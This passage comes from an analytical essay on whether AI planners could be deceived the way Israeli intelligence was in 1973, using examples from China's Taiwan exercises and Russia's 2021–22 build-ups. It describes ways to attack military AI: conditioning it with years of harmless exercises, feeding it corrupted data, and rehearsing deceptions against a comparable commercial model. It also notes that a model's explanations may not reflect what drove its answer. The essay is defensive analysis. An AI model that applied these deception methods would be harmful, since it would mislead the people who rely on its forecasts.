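Simpson also thinks such a grid would start with poor data. Nobody has records of future wars, so the designers would have to simulate them from their own beliefs about the enemy. If AMAN had trained a program in 1972, its simulated Egyptian offensives would presumably have begun with air strikes on Israel's airfields. A more powerful program would have learned the same thing from those simulations. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue more generally in *Military Deception* that any method of combining information depends on its built-in assumptions, and that wrong assumptions would mislead even a superintelligent AI.

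They expect AI to help an army that is hiding more than one that is searching, because an army can study its own forces in full while its opponent has only fragments of information about them. Their "fog of war machines" would plan deceptions automatically and could flood the opponent's sensors with meaningless signals. Egypt's deception instead gave Israel a clear but false picture. Such a picture reassures analysts, so they have no reason to ask for an alert, as they may well do when they are confused.

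Finkel, an Israeli brigadier general, suggests misleading an enemy's AI, partly to destroy the enemy's trust in it. The enemy might stop using such systems after one quick and badly mistaken decision. Finkel thinks such countermeasures could be cheaper than building an offensive AI, and compares them to GPS jammers, which are cheap.

These arguments date from 2019 to 2021 and include no test against a working military system. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, write that Chinese troops now learn to disguise vehicles from sensors and to feed corrupted data to an opponent's AI. They do not describe conditioning, a related form of deception that would mean holding genuine exercises for years to shape what the AI expects.

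### How far the comparison with AMAN holds

AMAN had more experience of its opponent at war than most AI planners would have. Israel had fought Egypt four times in 25 years, while American and Chinese forces have not fought each other since the Korean War. A program that always forecast peace would score almost perfectly on a record with so few wars. INSS's *Research in the Intelligence Community in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that every war is unique, so no representative sample exists from which a program could predict the next one.

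A long run of harmless exercises is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each exercise had a 14 per cent chance of turning into an attack, an observer would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing 20 harmless ones in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Twenty harmless exercises therefore cannot firmly rule out a 14 per cent risk, which is nearly three times the 5 per cent at which mobilizing made sense in the earlier example.

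Language models have an advantage here because they are trained on accounts of many wars, including this one. They can generate a warning that an exercise may be cover for an attack. But the models in Payne's games were presumably trained on the same history, and they still misjudged rivals who broke a pattern.

AMAN was also the only body that produced national estimates, and Maven is a partial parallel. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Stanley described it as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from front-line operators to the president. Meir, Dayan and Elazar also shared one picture, and they mistook their agreement for confirmation. But the United States has many intelligence agencies with their own analysts, and sharing a display does not oblige them to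 agree. The risk would grow if those analysts came to rely on the same summaries.

An opponent could learn more about an AI planner than Egypt probably knew about the Concept. Egypt's planners had to infer Israeli beliefs from newspaper interviews. Thunderforge was to use Microsoft's language models, and a rival could buy access to a similar commercial model, describe a planned exercise and have the model predict what would happen next. The rival could then change the exercise and repeat the test as often as needed. The rehearsal would be imperfect because the military version would have secret data and different instructions, but Egypt had no comparable way to test Zeira's reactions in advance.

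A machine might do better with false alarms. Calling up 200,000 reservists costs the same whoever recommends it, but checking a suspicion could become much easier. Ben-Porat needed reservists to test AMAN's estimate, whereas a program could direct another satellite at the same target without taking anyone away from work. However, easier checks could make alerts too frequent. A program that examined 1,000 signs a month and wrongly flagged one in a hundred would raise ten false alerts a month, and officers would soon get used to them. Geist and Blumenthal expect deception to bring more "readiness-fatigue" of this kind.

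It is less clear whether a machine would revise its assessment faster than AMAN did. Engineers can retrain a program far faster than anyone can change an officer's mind, but someone first has to notice that it needs retraining. Simpson expects a misled grid to correct itself once fighting starts, but that would have done little to prevent Israel's losses in the first days of the war.

Constant retraining also has a drawback, because a program that quickly forgets old data is easier for a rival to condition. Stanley's testimony mentions regional computing centres that would adapt models to local data, such as the equipment used in the Pacific or dialects in the Middle East. If engineers also adapted models to a rival's habits, the rival's exercises would become the training data.

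### What a machine allows that an officer does not

Zeira could not have given an estimate on 5 October as if he had never heard of the Concept, but a planning staff can withhold information from an AI planner and see how its forecast changes. The staff can run one copy with the full record, another without the last ten exercises and a third without the Soviet evacuation. If the forecast changes a great deal without the exercises and hardly at all without the evacuation, the estimate depends mainly on the exercises. An AI planner also has no career to protect and will not reprimand a subordinate for warning Northern Command.

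Comparing the program's forecasts from altered records is a more reliable test than asking it to explain itself. INSS complained in 2020 that learning systems could not give reasons for their conclusions. Current language models readily give reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

A major disadvantage of AI planners is that copies of the same program tend to reach the same conclusions. INSS warns that an AI system can repeat a mistake many times at high speed, in several machines at once. In October 1973, AMAN's analysts disagreed with one another, and although the official estimate hid this, a better director could have found out. A hundred copies of one program might all have given Zeira's answer, leaving no disagreement to discover.

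### China's exercises around Taiwan

Among present-day exercises, China's around Taiwan look most like Egypt's at the canal. Chinese forces held six large exercises there between August 2022 and December 2025. The first followed a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and lasted about a week. The other five each lasted three days or less. Chinese aircraft also operate near the island between exercises. Taiwan's defence ministry counted about 380 flights into its air defence identification zone in 2020 and more than 3,000 in 2024.

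A program that learned from this record might find two reassuring patterns. The exercises tend to follow something Beijing dislikes, such as a speech by Taiwan's president, and they end within days. An attack that began as an exercise shortly after a speech would fit both patterns until the shooting started. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the region, said in February 2025 that the exercises were rehearsals, and warned that an exercise might soon be able to hide the signs of a real attack.

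There is no public evidence that China intends the exercises as conditioning. Training its forces and putting pressure on Taiwan are reason enough to hold them. But Egypt also began its canal exercises to train its army, years before anyone drafted a deception plan, and those exercises still reassured Israel.

A full invasion would be hard to disguise as one of these exercises. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and China would need far more ships, troops and supplies than it has gathered for any of them. A blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island would need much less, and several of the exercises have rehearsed a blockade. A planner that watched only for an invasion fleet would repeat AMAN's mistake about war aims.

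### Russia's build-ups of 2021 and 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows that a false start need not discredit the next warning. In the spring of 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine, called this an exercise and then said the troops would go home. Some units left heavy equipment behind, as Egypt had done with its bridging equipment. Russia began massing troops again in the autumn.

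| | Spring 2021 | Winter 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the force | About 100,000 | 169,000 to 190,000 by an American estimate of 18 February, which included Russian-backed separatists |
| Announced return to base | 22 April, and many troops left | 15 February, while the build-up continued |
| Medical preparations | No prominent public reports of blood supplies | American officials reported blood supplies near the border in January |
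| Evidence of a plan to invade | The United States published none | American officials described one to the press in December |
| Outcome | Partial withdrawal | Invasion on 24 February |

The most important evidence concerned Russia's plans rather than its troops. Anyone could see the tanks in commercial satellite photographs, but not what Vladimir Putin meant to do with them. By early November 2021 Washington was worried enough to send CIA director William Burns to Moscow to warn the Russian government. A month later *The Washington Post* described an American intelligence assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops early in 2022.

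The blood supplies also suggested that Russia was preparing to attack. An exercise injures few people, and donated red cells keep for only about six weeks, so sending them to the border is wasteful unless a commander expects casualties. Reuters reported the movement on 28 January, citing American officials, and a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied it. Then an exercise in Belarus continued past its planned end on 20 February, and Belarus announced that the Russian troops would stay.

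American officials also raised a false alarm in 2022, when they mentioned 16 February as a possible date for Russia's attack on Ukraine and no attack came that day. Two days later President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. He could keep to the forecast because it was based on evidence about Putin's decision. For a program trained only on dates and deployments, the missed date would have been stronger grounds for lowering the estimated chance of an invasion.

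France drew a different conclusion from the same build-up. Its chief of defence staff, General Thierry Burkhard, told *Le Monde* after the invasion that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. The French were right about the expense, and AMAN was right that Egypt could not defeat Israel, but both services wrongly concluded that the attacker would judge the decision as they did. An AI planner could make the same error if it worked out a rival's best move and then predicted that the rival would choose it.

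Even with a correct warning, Ukraine still had to decide what to do. In January President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. He called up reservists on 22 February and ordered a general mobilization only after the invasion had begun. If the American warning had been a false alarm, Ukraine would have suffered the consequences. Washington also published much of its intelligence, as Marwan had suggested that Israel do in 1973, but Putin still attacked.

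### Safeguards and what they cost

A government can protect itself against a bad forecast by keeping enough troops in place to survive one. It could let an AI planner recommend more troops, but never fewer than it needs to hold until the reserves arrive. In 1973 Israel needed enough to hold both fronts for at least 24 hours. Taiwan has taken a related precaution. Its defence ministry told parliament in 2025 that units would respond to a sudden attack without waiting for orders. Finkel recommends what he calls flexibility, which includes training commanders to recover from surprises.

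Permanent readiness is expensive, which is why Israel relied on warning. A strong garrison can also look like preparation for an attack, which might lead the other side to hold exercises more often. So this safeguard works best where a small force can hold a narrow front or where the first hours matter most, and it is much harder to apply to a long border.

The planner should also give extra weight to signs that exercises do not normally produce, such as the evacuation of families in 1973 or the blood supplies in 2022. The planner's designers could record how often each sign appeared in past exercises, which is one of the two frequencies needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. A rival who learned which signs mattered could add them to his exercises, but he would have to waste blood or disrupt his allies' embassies each time.

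Such signs come late. The Soviet airlift began less than two days before the attack. That gave Israel enough time to mobilize, but a country with slower reserves would need more. The signs are also few, and the best often come from secret sources, so a planner that relied only on them would depend heavily on people like Marwan.

A second assessor helps only if its errors are independent. Suppose that a program misses one attack in five. In one case in ten it misses because of a belief that all its copies share. In the other nine cases, each copy has a separate one-in-nine chance of missing. The chance that three copies all miss is then

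0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.101

or about 10 per cent, and a hundred copies would do no better. Three assessors that each missed one attack in five, with fully independent errors, would all miss only 0.8 per cent of attacks.

Adding a second company's model would not be enough to make the second assessment independent, because language models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The second assessor should have different data and different people, and should be able to read the original reports instead of the first assessor's summaries. This would mean doing much of the work twice, and there would be more false alarms if either assessor could raise an alarm. Someone would still have to decide when they disagree. Israel's experience with its devil's advocate unit suggests that leaders find it easy to ignore an office whose job is to disagree.

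A defender can also make its responses to exercises harder to predict. If it never mobilizes, an attacker can count on surprise, and if it always mobilizes, it exhausts itself. Suppose that it mobilizes for a random share *q* of exercises. An attacker who gains *G* by surprising an unready defender and loses *L* by attacking a ready one should be deterred when

q > G / (G + L)

If an attacker would lose three times as much by attacking a ready defender as he would gain by surprise, mobilizing for slightly more than one exercise in four is enough to deter him.

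The formula assumes that the attacker cannot see the response in time to change his mind. Israel could hardly have hidden a call-up of 200,000 men, so Egypt could have waited for an exercise that Israel did not respond to. Random responses therefore suit measures that an opponent cannot easily observe, such as moving ammunition or switching on a secret listening device. Random responses are also risky in a crisis, when an unexplained mobilization might convince the other side that it was about to be attacked.

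A military can first test its planner on histories in which an exercise turns into an attack. The records of May and October 1973 would make a good pair, as would those of Ukraine in April 2021 and February 2022. The testers would have to change the names, dates and geography, because a language model could otherwise identify the Yom Kippur War and take the outcome from its training data. They should also score false alarms alongside missed attacks, or a program could pass by always predicting war.

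Few real cases exist, so the testers would have to invent most of the histories, and these would reflect their own beliefs about the enemy. AMAN's officers would have had trouble writing a history in which Egypt started a war it expected to lose. A military could ask outsiders to write some of the histories, including people who think its view of the enemy is wrong.

Commanders need such tests as well. From 2014 the Israeli army held an annual exercise that confronted the chief of staff and his advisers with surprise scenarios, which Finkel called a "mental vaccination" against another 1973. The army was still surprised again in 2023.
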